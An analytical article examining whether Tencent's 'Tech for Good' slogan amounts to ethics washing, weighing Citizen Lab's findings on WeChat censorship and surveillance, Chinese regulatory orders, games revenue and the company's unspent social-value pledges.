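# Criticism of Tencent's "Tech for Good" as Corporate Messaging and Ethics Washing

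## What the slogan promises and what the charge of ethics washing means

Tech for Good (科技向善, sometimes translated "Tech for Social Good") is the mission slogan of Tencent, a Chinese internet company founded in 1998 and listed in Hong Kong since 2004. Tencent runs messaging and social networks, publishes video games, and sells advertising, cloud computing and financial technology to other businesses, according to its sustainable social value report for 2025, *腾讯可持续社会价值报告 2025*. Its central product is an app for messaging, sharing posts and making payments, called Weixin in mainland China and WeChat abroad. The two versions had 1.4 billion combined monthly users, according to Tencent's *TCEHY Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). English-language writers mostly call both WeChat.

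Critics contrast the slogan with Tencent's conduct, citing political censorship and surveillance on WeChat, a business that relies on games, and compliance with the Chinese state. The charge is ethics washing, which roughly means using moral language to escape scrutiny or rules without changing one's behavior. Whether it fits Tencent depends first on what the company has promised, which has changed several times.

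### From research project to mission

The phrase came from Tencent Research Institute, the company's in-house policy research arm, rather than from top leadership. The institute's *Tech for Good* page carries the line "From 2017". A biography from CUHK Law (2026), the law faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, credits the institute's head, Si Xiao, with starting the project.

The fullest early chronology is in a 2019 essay by Zhou Yu, an editor at the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, available in English in *Tencent Wants to be the Good Guy* with an introduction by the podcaster Jordan Schneider. By Zhou's account, Tencent used the phrase internally in 2017 and first used it publicly on 20 January 2018, at a research institute event themed "Overload", where the former chief technology officer Zhang Zhidong (Tony Zhang) spoke. A second annual meeting followed in January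 2019. On 4 May 2019, Ma Huateng (Pony Ma), the chairman and chief executive, posted a note about the company's "new vision and mission" to his friends' feed on WeChat. Zhou treats that note as the real announcement, and complains that Tencent's website still stated the company's old hope of becoming "the most respected Internet enterprise".

The formal statement came on 11 November 2019, for Tencent's 21st anniversary. It promised users better products and called on the company to apply its innovations to culture, industry and social issues, according to Ding's report for the news outlet Caixin, *Tencent Marks Anniversary by Touting Its Tech as Good for Society* (2019). Tencent also dates the new vision to 2019 in its report on corporate social responsibility (CSR, what a company does for society beyond its business), *Driving Positive Change* (2020).

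Tencent has since given an earlier date for the mission. Chen (2025), the vice-president in charge of the company's social programmes, writes in *When Tech Meets Social Innovation* that Tencent adopted Tech for Good as its "guiding mission in 2018". The year matters because in 2018 Chinese regulators froze the approvals that let companies earn money from new games. If Tencent adopted the mission before the freeze, it could hardly have been a response to it. The earlier sources suggest that the phrase predates the freeze but became Tencent's mission only afterwards.

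As a last step, Tencent set up its Sustainable Social Value division (SSV) in April 2021 to run programmes in areas such as rural development, basic science, health and digital education. Tencent's CSR report for 2020, *责任升级 价值共生* (2021), dates a new company strategy to 19 April 2021. *可持续作答* (2026), Tencent's review of the division's work, puts spending on SSV projects at 15.7 billion yuan.

### Charity, self-examination, product, strategy

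People at Tencent have used the slogan to mean at least four things. The simplest is charity. Zhou writes that most onlookers understood it that way, and that Ma's own article of the same name, for *The Economist*'s annual *The World in 2019*, didn't go beyond that meaning.

The research institute meant something more demanding, which Zhou calls self-examination. Technology has created new problems, such as information overload, online rumours, data leaks and shops that charge loyal customers more, and technology companies should deal with the ones they cause. Tencent Research Institute's definition includes both ideas. One half is to release the potential of new technology for the benefit of most people, and the other is to "fulfill social responsibility in product and service" so that nobody misuses it. The same page quotes Tony Zhang calling Tech for Good a "product ability", without explaining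 the phrase. It seems to mean that doing good is a design skill, which a team can use or fail to use when it builds an app.

Since 2021, Tencent has described SSV as a strategic choice and explicitly not an extension of traditional charity. It says SSV works where the state's concerns, benefits to society and the company's strengths overlap. Including the state's concerns is striking in a company's account of its own ethics, though perhaps less so in China. Tencent also states openly that social value and commercial value should reinforce each other, with public trust contributing to business growth.

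These meanings imply very different tests for Tencent. If Tech for Good means charity, Tencent passes by giving money away, and 15.7 billion yuan is a lot of money whatever happens on WeChat. The other three meanings apply to its products. A company that promises to examine the harms of technology cannot leave out its app that more than a billion people use. Tencent's official explanation of its mission also commits it to building social responsibility into products and services, so it cannot defend the slogan by pointing to charity alone. Critics can therefore fairly judge the slogan by WeChat without arguing that the donations are fake.

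### "People first, AI for good"

In 2026 Tencent restated the mission for artificial intelligence. On 7 August, *马化腾最新发言曝光* (2026), a story from the technology news site Kuai Keji (快科技), reported that social media accounts had exposed a recent internal speech by Ma, and it printed what it called the full text. The speech used the slogan "以人为本，AI向善" ("people first, AI for good").

Nearly all of the text comes from Ma's signed foreword to Tencent's social value report for 2025, a public document whose file name carries the date 20 July. The press version rewords and pads many of the sentences. Kuai Keji also adds introductory remarks, not found in the foreword, about WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI agent for office work. These include the claim that Ma attends almost every core product meeting about it. The story gives no date or place for a speech. The source matters to the charge of ethics washing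 because remarks leaked from a staff meeting might show what Ma tells colleagues in private, whereas a signed foreword is a public claim, written for outsiders, that critics can hold against the company.

Ma writes in the foreword that "people first, AI for good" is how Tencent carries out its mission in the age of AI, and he divides the idea into three parts. First, AI should benefit as many ordinary people as possible, which requires tools that are cheap and easy to use. Second, AI safety is "invisible infrastructure". Third, public trust in AI begins with helping the weakest, such as old people and rural children. The statement that matters most for the critics is in the second part, where Ma calls respect for users' privacy and safety Tencent's unshakeable bottom line. He adds that the company sets safety red lines throughout research and development, but the foreword does not list them.

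The wording was not entirely new. The title of the previous year's report, Tencent's *AI向善 生态共创*, already opened with "AI for good". Tencent has kept using it. Xi Dan, a senior vice-president, used the full phrase at the Wuzhen internet summit on 4 November, according to 财闻's *腾讯奚丹：AI时代更考验企业和企业家的视野与责任担当* (2026). Later that month, in the anniversary talk published in 凤凰网's *腾讯28周年司庆讲话* (2026), Tencent's leaders spelled out "people-first AI" as three commitments: AI must benefit humanity and society, stay under human control, and strengthen human creativity. Privacy is not among them. In its published AI principles, Tencent calls Tech for Good the foundation for how it develops and deploys AI.

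### What ethics washing means

The term "ethics washing" comes from arguments about Western technology companies. In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Green (2021) defines it as "adopting the language of ethics to diminish public scrutiny" and to avoid regulation that would demand real concessions. Green thinks technology companies' ethics codes suit this purpose because their principles are too abstract to settle any particular case, and the ethics boards behind them usually have no power to stop a project.

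Green's most vivid evidence comes from two insiders. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher, sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, where 4 of the 52 members were ethicists. He was assigned to draft red lines, uses of AI that nobody should pursue. Industry representatives who wanted a "positive vision" had them removed, and Metzinger concluded that the industry was using ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". Rodrigo Ochigame, a graduate student who had worked in the AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, described how companies funded research and conferences on "ethical AI" as part of an effort to avoid legally enforceable limits on their products. Some readers objected that this account dismissed many scholars and activists who work under the label of ethics to expose harm.

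Applied to Tencent, the charge breaks down into three premises:

1. Tencent makes an ethical claim.
2. Its conduct contradicts the claim.
3. The claim serves to lower scrutiny or to ward off rules.

A charge of ethics washing requires all three conditions. If only the first two hold, the charge is hypocrisy. A minister who lectures the public about saving water and then fills a private pool is a hypocrite, even if the lecture doesn't shield the minister from anything. A railway that promises step-free stations, spends the money and finishes half of them on time has failed at a sincere aim, and its spending is the kind of change that ethics washing leaves out. A brewery that truthfully advertises the flood relief it paid for, so that customers will like it, is doing ordinary publicity.

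The first premise is easy to accept. Besides the mission and Ma's line on privacy, Seng Yee Lau, a senior Tencent executive, told the *Financial Times* that "we actually care more about user privacy", according to WARC. The second premise rests on evidence about what the company does, above all findings on censorship and surveillance on WeChat by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto.

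The third is the hard one because it concerns a claim's purpose. Green speaks of a strategy, which suggests that somebody intends to lower scrutiny, and a document showing that intention would be the best proof. But a slogan can lower scrutiny without anyone having planned it, so evidence of the effect would count as well. A critic with neither kind of evidence has shown hypocrisy at most. In one of Green's examples, Microsoft promised not to deploy facial recognition where it would put democratic freedoms at risk, then invested in AnyVision, an Israeli company whose technology supports military surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank. The investment clearly contradicts the promise, but it does not by itself show whether the promise also kept regulators away.

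China complicates this premise further. In Green's cases, companies talk about ethics so that legislators will not regulate them. Lau comes close to that position when saying that good comes from within the individual and that governments do not enforce it. But the Chinese government does regulate Tencent, and the 2025 report lists both legal regulation and companies' self-discipline among the things that should govern AI. In China, Tencent more likely uses the slogan to win regulators' goodwill. That would still be ethics washing if the goodwill led to lighter rules or less scrutiny. If Tencent merely does what the state asks and advertises the fact, it would be more accurate to call this publicized compliance.

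### The doubters of 2019

Doubts about the slogan date from its public launch. Zhou begins an essay from the summer of 2019 with the suspicion that Tech for Good "can only be for commercialization and development", because Tencent has always been a company of products and sales. Older users, Zhou writes, remember how QQ, Tencent's earlier messaging service, got students to spend half their pocket money on lit-up icons. Executives gave the phrase different meanings, and the public relations department never defined it. Zhou also finds a "strong 'Government Relations' tendency" in it, and points to an article that Si Xiao published that June in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School. Zhou had asked Si earlier that year how Tech for Good differed from ordinary CSR, and in the article Si treated it as part of CSR.

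This gives some support to the third premise, since it matters whom a company addresses when it explains its ethics. It gives much less support to the second. The complaint about the QQ icons concerns conduct from before the slogan, and the essay does not discuss censorship on WeChat. The proposed remedy is odder still, because Zhou distrusts Tencent's motives but wants technology companies to settle disputes with their users inside their own platforms. Zhou argues that government intervention often ends in disaster for both companies and users, and that the European Union's data protection law was ill-considered. This is close to the case for self-regulation that Green's critics regard as the purpose of ethics washing.

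Schneider is blunter. In the introduction to the translation he made with Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinaAI newsletter, he says that Ma "caught the Corporate Social Responsibility bug" after the games freeze had cut into Tencent's earnings. He judges that Tencent's CSR is for now focused "more on appeasing the government than the people". A shorter version, TechNode's *Tencent wants to do good*, links the change of mission statement itself to the freeze. Schneider's evidence is the order of events, and he offers no testimony from inside the company. His case is weaker still because the slogan already existed. The freeze may explain why Ma made it the company's mission, but not where it came from. On the second premise, Schneider writes that Tencent says it does not store messages, while "police clearly have access to chat records". He cites no source for this, so it is more a lead to check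 than evidence.

Neither Zhou nor Schneider uses the term "ethics washing". Green does, but about technology companies in general, with examples from Silicon Valley and Brussels. Applying the charge to Tencent therefore means combining Green's concept with evidence that other people gathered for other purposes. One academic source, Li and Zhang's *Technology for Good?* (2025), used documents and expert interviews to study how Tencent adapted its CSR, including by creating SSV, as Chinese regulation grew stricter. Li and Zhang call Tencent an "institutional chameleon", meaning an organisation that changes how it presents itself to suit its regulator. This supports the link between the slogan and state pressure, but a company that adapts in this way may also change its conduct, and ethics washing requires that its conduct stay the same.

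## WeChat censorship, surveillance and data practices

Whether Tencent's conduct contradicts its slogan depends largely on WeChat's practices. Most of what outsiders know about how WeChat treats messages comes from Citizen Lab. Its researchers have no access to Tencent's servers, so they send messages between accounts they control, note which ones arrive, and reverse-engineer the app to see what it transmits.

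### How WeChat blocks messages and files

Political censorship on WeChat depends on whether the account is China-registered, meaning that its owner first registered it with a mainland Chinese phone number. Such an account stays under the Chinese terms of service even if the owner later links a foreign number. According to Citizen Lab's *WeChat Surveillance Explained*, every message passes through a Tencent server, which checks it for banned keywords before delivering it. If the server blocks a message, it notifies neither the sender nor the recipient.

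What WeChat blocks changes with the news. After the dissident and Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, it blocked messages containing his name. Around that year's Communist Party congress, it blocked even neutral references to official party policy. In early 2020, it blocked messages that combined the Chinese names for the US Center for Disease Control and the coronavirus. Citizen Lab found more than 500 such keyword combinations about the outbreak, according to the South China Morning Post's *WeChat surveils international accounts to decide what to censor for Chinese users*. Chinese rules make companies liable for what their users post. But the rules are vague, and Citizen Lab found no central list of keywords that the authorities give to companies, so Tencent has to decide much of what to block.

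Files need a different method, because analysing an image takes time. WeChat keeps a list of hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Changing a file even slightly produces a different hash. When somebody sends a file to a China-registered account, WeChat computes its hash and blocks the file immediately if the hash is on the list. An unknown file usually goes through, and WeChat analyses it afterwards. It scans both documents and images for sensitive text, and also compares each image as a whole with a blacklist. If it judges the file sensitive, it adds the hash to the list so that later copies are blocked. By late 2019 WeChat could sometimes block a new image immediately, but not a new document.

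Citizen Lab calls the analysis step content surveillance. It can happen without any blocking, which is what makes it hard to detect.

### The experiments on foreign accounts

Users abroad had seemed to be outside this system. An earlier Citizen Lab study found that international accounts could open websites WeChat blocked for China accounts, although WeChat occasionally blocked gambling and pornography for them too. When asked whether foreign users were also safe from surveillance if they talked only to each other, the researchers said they thought so, and afterwards looked for a way to check. Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch*, published in May 2020, reports the results.

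The researchers used the hash list to test whether WeChat analysed files shared only among foreign accounts. They set up one group chat with three accounts registered to Canadian phone numbers, and a second with two Canadian accounts and one Chinese account. They sent a sensitive file in the first chat, then in the second. If WeChat blocked it immediately in the second chat, it had probably analysed the file while only foreign accounts were exchanging it. Each test needed a file new to WeChat, because the test itself could add a file to the list. They made new files by adding random characters to a Word document that named the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and random bytes to a cartoon of Liu Xiaobo.

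The first test took place on 27 November 2019, sixteen days after Tencent formally announced Tech for Good as its mission. In all three tests, held on that day and two later ones, the researchers first sent a document between the foreign accounts, and WeChat then blocked it for the Chinese account. They also sent at least 100 other documents without that first step, and WeChat blocked none of them on first sending. Three tests is very few, but if the first step made no difference, the chance that the only three documents blocked out of 103 would be the three sent with it is about 1 in 177,000. The other documents came from exploratory checks rather than a planned control, which weakens the comparison. However, the researchers sent them both before the first test and between the later ones, so a change in WeChat's software is an unlikely explanation.

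The results for images were less clear because WeChat could already block some new images immediately. It blocked all 60 images that had first been sent through the foreign chat and 49 of the 60 that had not. Citizen Lab reports a probability of 0.00078 that chance alone would produce a difference this large. That figure matches a one-sided test with a continuity correction (a small adjustment for whole-number counts). A two-sided test would double it to about 0.0016, which is still strong evidence.

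The most convincing experiment relied on a known flaw in MD5, the hash function WeChat used. The flaw makes it possible to construct two different images with the same hash. On 30 January 2020 the researchers built 20 such pairs, each with one sensitive and one harmless image. They sent the sensitive images in the foreign chat and, a minute later, the harmless ones in the chat with the Chinese account. WeChat blocked all 20 harmless images. In the control, the researchers sent 20 harmless images built in the same way but never sent their sensitive partners, and WeChat blocked none. This difference is hard to explain unless WeChat had judged the sensitive images in the foreign chat and added their hashes to the list it uses against Chinese accounts.

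The researchers also tested WeChat's recall feature, which lets users withdraw a message within two minutes. WeChat's support pages advised users in the European Union to use it to remove personal information from chats. The researchers sent a sensitive document between foreign accounts, recalled it at once, waited an hour and sent it to the chat with the Chinese account. WeChat blocked it in 10 of 10 tests, including five that used an account with a Belgian phone number and a connection through Belgium. Recalling a document did not remove its hash from the list. The test can't show whether WeChat also kept the document or linked the hash to the sender.

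### What the measurements leave open

Citizen Lab found that WeChat analysed foreign users' files and that the resulting censorship affected people in China. It saw no blocking between foreign accounts. The study covers only documents and images, because its method can't detect surveillance of ordinary chat text. The method also can't show how long the practice had gone on before November 2019.

The study also did not show that the Chinese government directed the surveillance or received anything from it. Citizen Lab suggests three possible reasons why WeChat used foreign users' files to censor people in China. Chinese users can't discuss banned topics, so they may supply too few examples to keep the system up to date. Analysing everyone's files may be simpler than analysing only some. Or Tencent may scan foreign files for other things, such as terrorist material or pornography, and catch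 political content as a side effect.

A larger problem for critics in 2026 is that the evidence is old. Citizen Lab's studies of WeChat from 2023 and 2024 cite the 2020 finding as earlier work and don't repeat the experiments. Neither Citizen Lab nor anyone else seems to have published a retest in 2025 or 2026. One reason may be that the experiments need a Chinese account, and strict identity checks have made Chinese phone numbers hard for researchers to get. WeChat still separates its users in the same way, since its *Privacy Policy* applies only to people who registered with a number from outside the mainland. But Tencent could have stopped analysing these users' files for political content without anyone outside the company noticing. The finding is therefore strong evidence about Tencent's conduct in the months after it adopted the slogan, but much weaker evidence against Ma's 2026 promise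 that privacy is the company's bottom line.

### Tencent's replies

Tencent had several chances to explain the practice before the study came out. On 29 November 2019, one of the researchers used Canada's privacy law to request their own data from Tencent, including any hashes of their files and any use of them for censorship in China. Tencent's Singapore office answered within days and helped the researcher use an export tool. The export contained account details, contacts and login devices, but nothing about hashes. The researcher asked again on 18 December and got no answer. The Shenzhen office never replied.

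On 20 January 2020, Citizen Lab sent eight detailed questions to Tencent's international data protection office, and on 3 February it sent a reminder. Citizen Lab says the office did not acknowledge the questions, but Inquirer's *WeChat content outside China used for censorship* (2020) reports that WeChat confirmed in February that it had received them. According to both, Tencent did not answer them.

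Tencent replied publicly the day after publication, saying that "all content shared among international users of WeChat is private" and that privacy and data security were core values. In a fuller version of the statement, given to CNBC and quoted in Digital Trends' *WeChat reportedly spying on foreigners to feed censorship algorithms in China*, the company added that it took the report seriously and complied with the law in every country where it operates.

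Tencent's statement doesn't address the measurements. It may well be true if "private" means that other users can't see the content, but nobody had claimed that they could. If "private" means that Tencent doesn't analyse the content, the company needs to explain why WeChat blocked 20 harmless images solely because of their hashes. Tencent did not dispute the experiments, offer another interpretation or say that it would change anything.

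The claim about legality is harder to dismiss. WeChat's international terms gave Tencent and its affiliates a broad licence to use people's content to develop WeChat "and our other services", and Citizen Lab thinks Tencent could plausibly cite this to justify the analysis. It found it unclear what basis Tencent had for passing the hashes to the Chinese side of the business. Even if both steps were legal, an ordinary user could not have learned of them from the documents. Citizen Lab's complaint is this lack of transparency, and its study does not accuse Tencent of ethics washing.

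Quartz's *Tencent's WeChat denies storing chat history* quotes an earlier statement that WeChat's technical model "does not store or analyze user chats". Quartz called this false or at least misleading, partly because Chinese law required internet companies to keep logs for at least six months. The claim about analysis is easier to check, because a server that blocks messages for their keywords has to analyse them in some sense, even if no employee reads them.

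Federated Hermes' *Tencent case study* (2023) describes the asset manager's talks with Tencent on behalf of shareholders from 2019. In 2020 it raised the reported surveillance of foreign accounts and recommended that Tencent explain its privacy procedures in more detail. It also asked for regular reports on government requests for data. Tencent said it was prepared to comply with China's new privacy law, and later published a policy under which it checks government demands and obeys the valid ones. By the end of 2023 it had not published the regular reports. Invited to comment, Tencent said that it held itself to "the highest standards" and tried to follow the law in each country, much as it had told the press in 2020.

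Tencent changed some of its practices, though not all of the changes were a response to these investors. In 2018, before the talks began, it gathered its privacy policies in one place and let WeChat users opt out of personalised advertisements. In 2023 it adopted a policy on AI data that calls for collecting as little as possible. The ratings firm Sustainalytics had earlier alleged that Tencent breached a United Nations principle through content moderation and data sharing. It later moved the company from medium to low risk, crediting a new compliance task force and regular privacy assessments, among other things. These may be real improvements in procedure, but the case study, which Tencent checked for accuracy, reports no answer on whether WeChat still adds foreign users' files to its censorship list.

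### Tracking, encryption and keyboards

Citizen Lab's later work covers more ordinary privacy questions, and some of it favours Tencent. The lab's *Should We Chat?* (2023) examined what WeChat's Android app sent to Tencent's servers from an account registered to an American phone number. For messages and Moments, WeChat's feed of friends' posts, the app generally sent little more than those functions needed, which matched the international privacy policy.

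Mini programs are small apps that run inside WeChat, offering services such as shopping, taxis and health care. Citizen Lab tested a demonstration program and five popular ones, including the shopping service Pinduoduo and the taxi service Didi, and found that WeChat itself collected detailed records of what users did in them. Neither users nor developers could opt out. Citizen Lab compares this to Google adding its own tracking software to every app in its store. Users who let a mini program see their location also had to give WeChat that permission.

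The privacy policy obscured this by implying that only outside developers collected data from mini programs. It also described some of WeChat's own features, such as advanced search, as third-party services run by Weixin, although the app showed no division between them and sent both kinds of data to the same server. This is a fairly clear lapse for a company that promises social responsibility in its products, though a common one in the industry. The researchers could not test the app with Chinese phone numbers, so the study does not describe the version most users have.

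Citizen Lab's *Should We Chat, Too?* (2024) examines the encryption that protects messages on their way to Tencent. WeChat encrypts its data twice. The outer layer, MMTLS, is Tencent's modified version of TLS, the standard protocol for secure internet connections. The inner layer is an older system that was WeChat's only protection until 2016.

The inner layer had the worse faults. It left users' account IDs unencrypted, relied on an integrity check that an attacker could forge, and used the same key for everything a logged-in user sent until they restarted the app. The outer layer protected against these faults but had weaknesses of its own. Much of its traffic lacked forward secrecy, which limits how much an attacker can read after stealing a key. The outer layer also varied one of its encryption inputs predictably, which standards bodies advise against. Yet the researchers could not break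 the two layers together and knew of no attack that would let an eavesdropper read WeChat messages.

Citizen Lab reported its findings on 24 April 2024, and Tencent replied on 17 May. Tencent said that the outer layer was secure, and that it had already moved the inner layer's core traffic to stronger encryption and was gradually moving the rest. It did not accept Citizen Lab's main recommendation, to replace MMTLS with standard TLS. Still, the reply addressed the technical points specifically, which Tencent's answers about surveillance never did.

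Neither layer of WeChat's encryption prevents Tencent from reading messages. WeChat doesn't use end-to-end encryption, which allows only the sender's and recipient's devices to read a message, and Citizen Lab states that the company's servers "can and do decrypt and read each transmitted message". This doesn't show misuse, and some other messaging services work the same way. But keyword blocking on the server requires access to the text of messages, so Tencent could not introduce end-to-end encryption for its Chinese users and keep its present system of censorship.

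The most serious security flaw that Citizen Lab found in a Tencent product was in Sogou Input Method, a Chinese keyboard app with more than 450 million monthly users. The app sends what people type to a server, which suggests characters. *Please Do Not Make It Public* (Citizen Lab, 2023) showed that Sogou's home-made encryption let an eavesdropper on the network read keystrokes from the Windows and Android versions. The attacker could capture an encrypted request and send altered copies to Sogou's server, which returned error codes that revealed whether each copy decrypted to a properly formed message. Recovering each byte took at most 256 attempts. The Android version also transmitted a list of every app on the phone, for no purpose that Citizen Lab could identify.

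Tencent's security centre first answered that the issue posed little or no risk. Less than a month later, by 20 July 2023, Sogou had released fixed versions. In 2024, a follow-up study, *The not-so-silent type*, tested keyboard apps from nine companies and found critical flaws in those of eight. The eight included Tencent, Baidu and iFlytek, according to Dark Reading's *Most Chinese keyboard apps vulnerable to eavesdropping*. The flaws put users in real danger, but they look like bad engineering that was common across the industry, and Tencent fixed Sogou after outsiders reported the problem. They are much weaker evidence against the slogan than the hash list, because someone at Tencent had to build that list.

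### The orders of 2021

Chinese regulators have also criticized Tencent's handling of data. In August 2021, according to NDTV, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said that 43 apps, including WeChat, had illegally transferred users' contact lists and location data, and gave the companies until 25 August to fix the problem.

A second order followed on 3 November, two days after China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect. Reuters' *China ministry orders 38 apps to rectify excessive collection of personal data* (2021) reports that the ministry set a deadline of 9 November and threatened penalties. It describes all 38 apps as having collected unnecessary information, whereas Deng's *Beijing orders fresh batch of apps, including some run by Tencent* reports that the ministry accused QQ Music, Tencent's streaming app, of excessive collection, and Tencent News and the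 karaoke app WeSing of misleading users. Neither report lists WeChat among the offenders this time.

Three weeks later the ministry required Tencent to submit every new app and update for inspection before release. The Star's *China freezes new Tencent apps, updates for data privacy review* (2021) cited people with knowledge of the order as saying that the ministry had caught nine Tencent products breaking data protection rules on four earlier occasions. The testing was to run from 24 November to 31 December, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent app updates to be screened for user data infringements before release*. Rappler's *China tells Tencent to submit new apps, updates for inspection* reported Tencent's response that it was "continuously working to enhance user protection features" and cooperating with the agencies concerned.

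These findings warrant some caution because the ministry was in the middle of a wide campaign against technology companies, and the news reports contain no measurements that an outsider could check. But repeated breaches across nine products are hard to blame on one careless team, and by then Tech for Good had been Tencent's mission for two years. The reported complaints concerned commercial uses of data and misleading design, not the political analysis of foreign users' files. Updates resumed for nine apps, including QQ Music, after about three weeks, according to South China Morning Post's *China tech crackdown*.

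## Games revenue, state pressure and the motive for doing good

The Chinese government, which disciplined Tencent over data, also decides which games the company may sell and how long children may play them. Critics infer that Tencent committed to doing good in order to please the state. This inference matters even to readers who already accept that WeChat contradicts the slogan, because whether a slogan is ethics washing depends on the company's purpose in using it.

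### How much Tencent depends on games

Games brought in 241.6 billion of Tencent's 751.8 billion yuan of revenue in 2025, or 32 percent, according to Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026). Players in China accounted for 164.2 billion of the games revenue. Games' share of total revenue was again 32 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Domestic games revenue rose 11 percent to 47.6 billion yuan in that quarter and international games revenue fell 9 percent to 18.9 billion, according to Yicai's *腾讯控股：第三季度本土市场游戏收入同比增长11%* (2026).

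These figures slightly understate Tencent's dependence on games, because the company counts some sales of in-game items as social network revenue. Games also probably matter more to profit than to revenue. The division that includes games had a gross margin of 60 percent in 2025, compared with 51 percent for financial technology and business services, and Tencent attributes the division's higher gross profit to games it develops itself.

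The complaint about Tencent's games concerns children. Selling games doesn't in itself breach the "Tech for Good" slogan, since Tencent never promised to stop. In CKGSB's *Empowering innovation* (2024), Zhu Rui, a marketing professor at the business school, recalls that around 2017 the media ran many reports of children addicted to online games, and parents were angry that games companies did so little. The state later capped minors' play at three hours a week. Zeng (2024), in *Corporate Social Responsibility in China*, calls the cap a big blow to companies such as Tencent, and puts Tencent's loss of market value from the regulatory crackdown on games at more than $60 billion. The damage to sales doesn't seem to have lasted, as Tencent's domestic games revenue grew 18 percent in 2025.

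It is harder to know whether children now play less. Any figure Tencent gives for minors' playing time can include only the players it recognises as minors, and a child using a grandparent's account counts as an adult. A low figure could therefore mean that the limits work or that children have got around them. Finding out which would take a survey of children or an outside audit of accounts.

### Did the games freeze produce the slogan?

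The phrase is older than the 2018 freeze on games approvals, so Schneider's theory can explain at most why Ma made it the company's mission. Zhu recalls that large Chinese internet companies began to weigh profit against justice in about 2017, when parents were angry about games, and she thinks public opinion often pushes companies into such changes. If that holds for Tencent, games may have influenced the slogan's origin through pressure from parents instead of regulators. But Zhu offers no document or testimony from inside Tencent, and the research institute's first public event on the theme was about information overload.

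Zeng, a legal scholar at the University of Essex, makes the freeze theory more plausible by explaining how such pressure works. She interviewed 41 company lawyers, law-firm lawyers and entrepreneurs across China in 2020 and 2021. She argues that the Communist Party largely decides what counts as corporate social responsibility, and that officials enforce its wishes with permits, loans, subsidies, inspections and fines. Officials can often choose whether and when to approve something, so companies have good reason to stay friendly with them. Zeng also cites research showing that companies in heavily regulated industries feel more pressure to do social work. This applies to games publishers, which can't charge for a new title without official approval.

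However, this argument is about Chinese companies in general. Zeng quotes seven of her interviewees directly and identifies none of them as working for Tencent. The freeze is a reasonable explanation for the change of mission, but parental anger, the institute's own work and ordinary concern for reputation could also explain it.

### The pledges of 2021

The evidence about motive is much better for 2021, partly because some of it comes from Tencent. On 10 April that year, Chinese regulators fined Alibaba, Tencent's main rival, a record 2.8 billion US dollars for abusing its market position. Nine days later Tencent pledged 50 billion yuan to "sustainable social values". The Star's *Tencent’s Ma dangles billions in aid as antitrust scrutiny grows* noted that the programme echoed Xi Jinping's priorities, above all rural revitalisation. It also reported that Tencent meant to fold its existing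 foundation and charity work into a new unit, so some of the unit's work would not be new.

On 17 August the Chinese leadership met to discuss common prosperity, its policy of narrowing inequality. The minutes, published the next day, called for rich people and companies to give more back to society. That same day, Tencent pledged another 50 billion yuan for purposes such as raising the incomes of the poor and improving medical assistance. It called the pledge "a proactive response to the national initiative", according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Doubles Social Aid to $15 Billion as Scrutiny Grows* (2021).

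Tencent's own statement shows at least part of what prompted the August pledge. The evidence for April is less direct. The World Internet Conference (2026) writes that Tencent changed its strategy in 2021 "in response to national development strategies", but that is a later description by an outside body. The April announcement came nine days after Alibaba's fine, which suggests a link, though a company could hardly design a programme of that size, with a new division to run it, that quickly. Tencent more likely had the plan ready and chose when to announce it, or had expected the pressure for months.

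Zeng treats the whole 100 billion yuan as a pledge made the day after the common prosperity announcement, but Tencent had promised half of it four months earlier. She also presents the pledges as following a series of new rules, but by the dates in her own footnotes, some of the rules came later. The legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law two days after Tencent's second pledge, regulators issued the new cybersecurity review measures that December, and the revised Anti-Monopoly Law followed in June 2022. Companies may have expected these rules, so the pressure was probably real, but regulators kept tightening the rules after Tencent had promised the money.

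### What Tencent has spent

| Item | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Tencent's two pledges of 2021 | 100 |
| Net profit in 2020 | about 160 |
| Reported spending on SSV projects, by 2026 | 15.7 |
| SSV and common prosperity costs in 2025 | 2.57 |
| Net profit in 2025 | 229.8 |
| Share buybacks in 2025 | about 73 |

Zeng says Alibaba and Tencent each promised roughly a third of their 2020 profit, but by her own figures Tencent promised more than 60 percent. The August pledge alone would be about a third. She also says both companies had five years to spend the money, while Caixin Global's report on Tencent mentions no deadline. If there was one, Tencent has missed it. About five years after the first pledge, its reported spending on SSV projects was less than a sixth of the two pledges combined, or just under a third of the April pledge alone.

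Tencent's spending on the pledge does not appear to be increasing. The company recorded SSV and common prosperity costs of 2.57 billion yuan in both 2024 and 2025, although its profit grew by 17 percent. The 2025 costs were about 1.1 percent of that year's profit. At this rate, Tencent would need roughly another 33 years to spend the rest of the 100 billion yuan it pledged. This estimate is rough because Tencent may count investments towards the pledge that never appear as costs, but even a generous allowance for them leaves a large gap between the amount pledged and the amount spent.

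Users have given a good deal of the money that flows through Tencent's charity tools. Tencent made a real contribution by building tools that make giving easy, but that is different from donating the money itself. Chen puts donations through Weixin at more than 30 billion yuan in ten years, about twice what Tencent reports spending on SSV projects. The 99 Giving Day campaign alone brought in 3.8 billion yuan from the public in 2023, according to Tencent (2024).

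Tencent's presentation of these costs to investors is also slightly awkward. It publishes its profit under international accounting standards, which includes them, and an adjusted profit, which leaves them out. In its results for 2021, when the adjusted figure already excluded the social costs, Tencent (2022) explained that this figure was meant to reflect "core earnings" by removing certain one-time or non-cash items. But donations are usually cash, and costs that recur every year are hard to call one-time. Tencent also says social value is part of its core strategy, so it is odd to leave spending on it out of core earnings. Tencent does list the costs openly, and they change the adjusted profit by only about one percent, though that small percentage also indicates how much of the strategy this spending represents.

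### Obedience instead of evasion

Tencent did not use its pledges to argue against regulation. On the day of the second pledge, its executives told investors that regulation of the internet industry had been "quite loose" for its size and importance, and warned them to expect more. They also stressed Tencent's efforts against gaming addiction among minors, an issue Caixin Global called a key point of contention for Xi's administration.

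This fits Li and Zhang's description of Tencent as an "institutional chameleon". Their documents and expert interviews are good evidence of what Tencent changed and how it explained the changes, but weaker evidence of what its leaders privately wanted.

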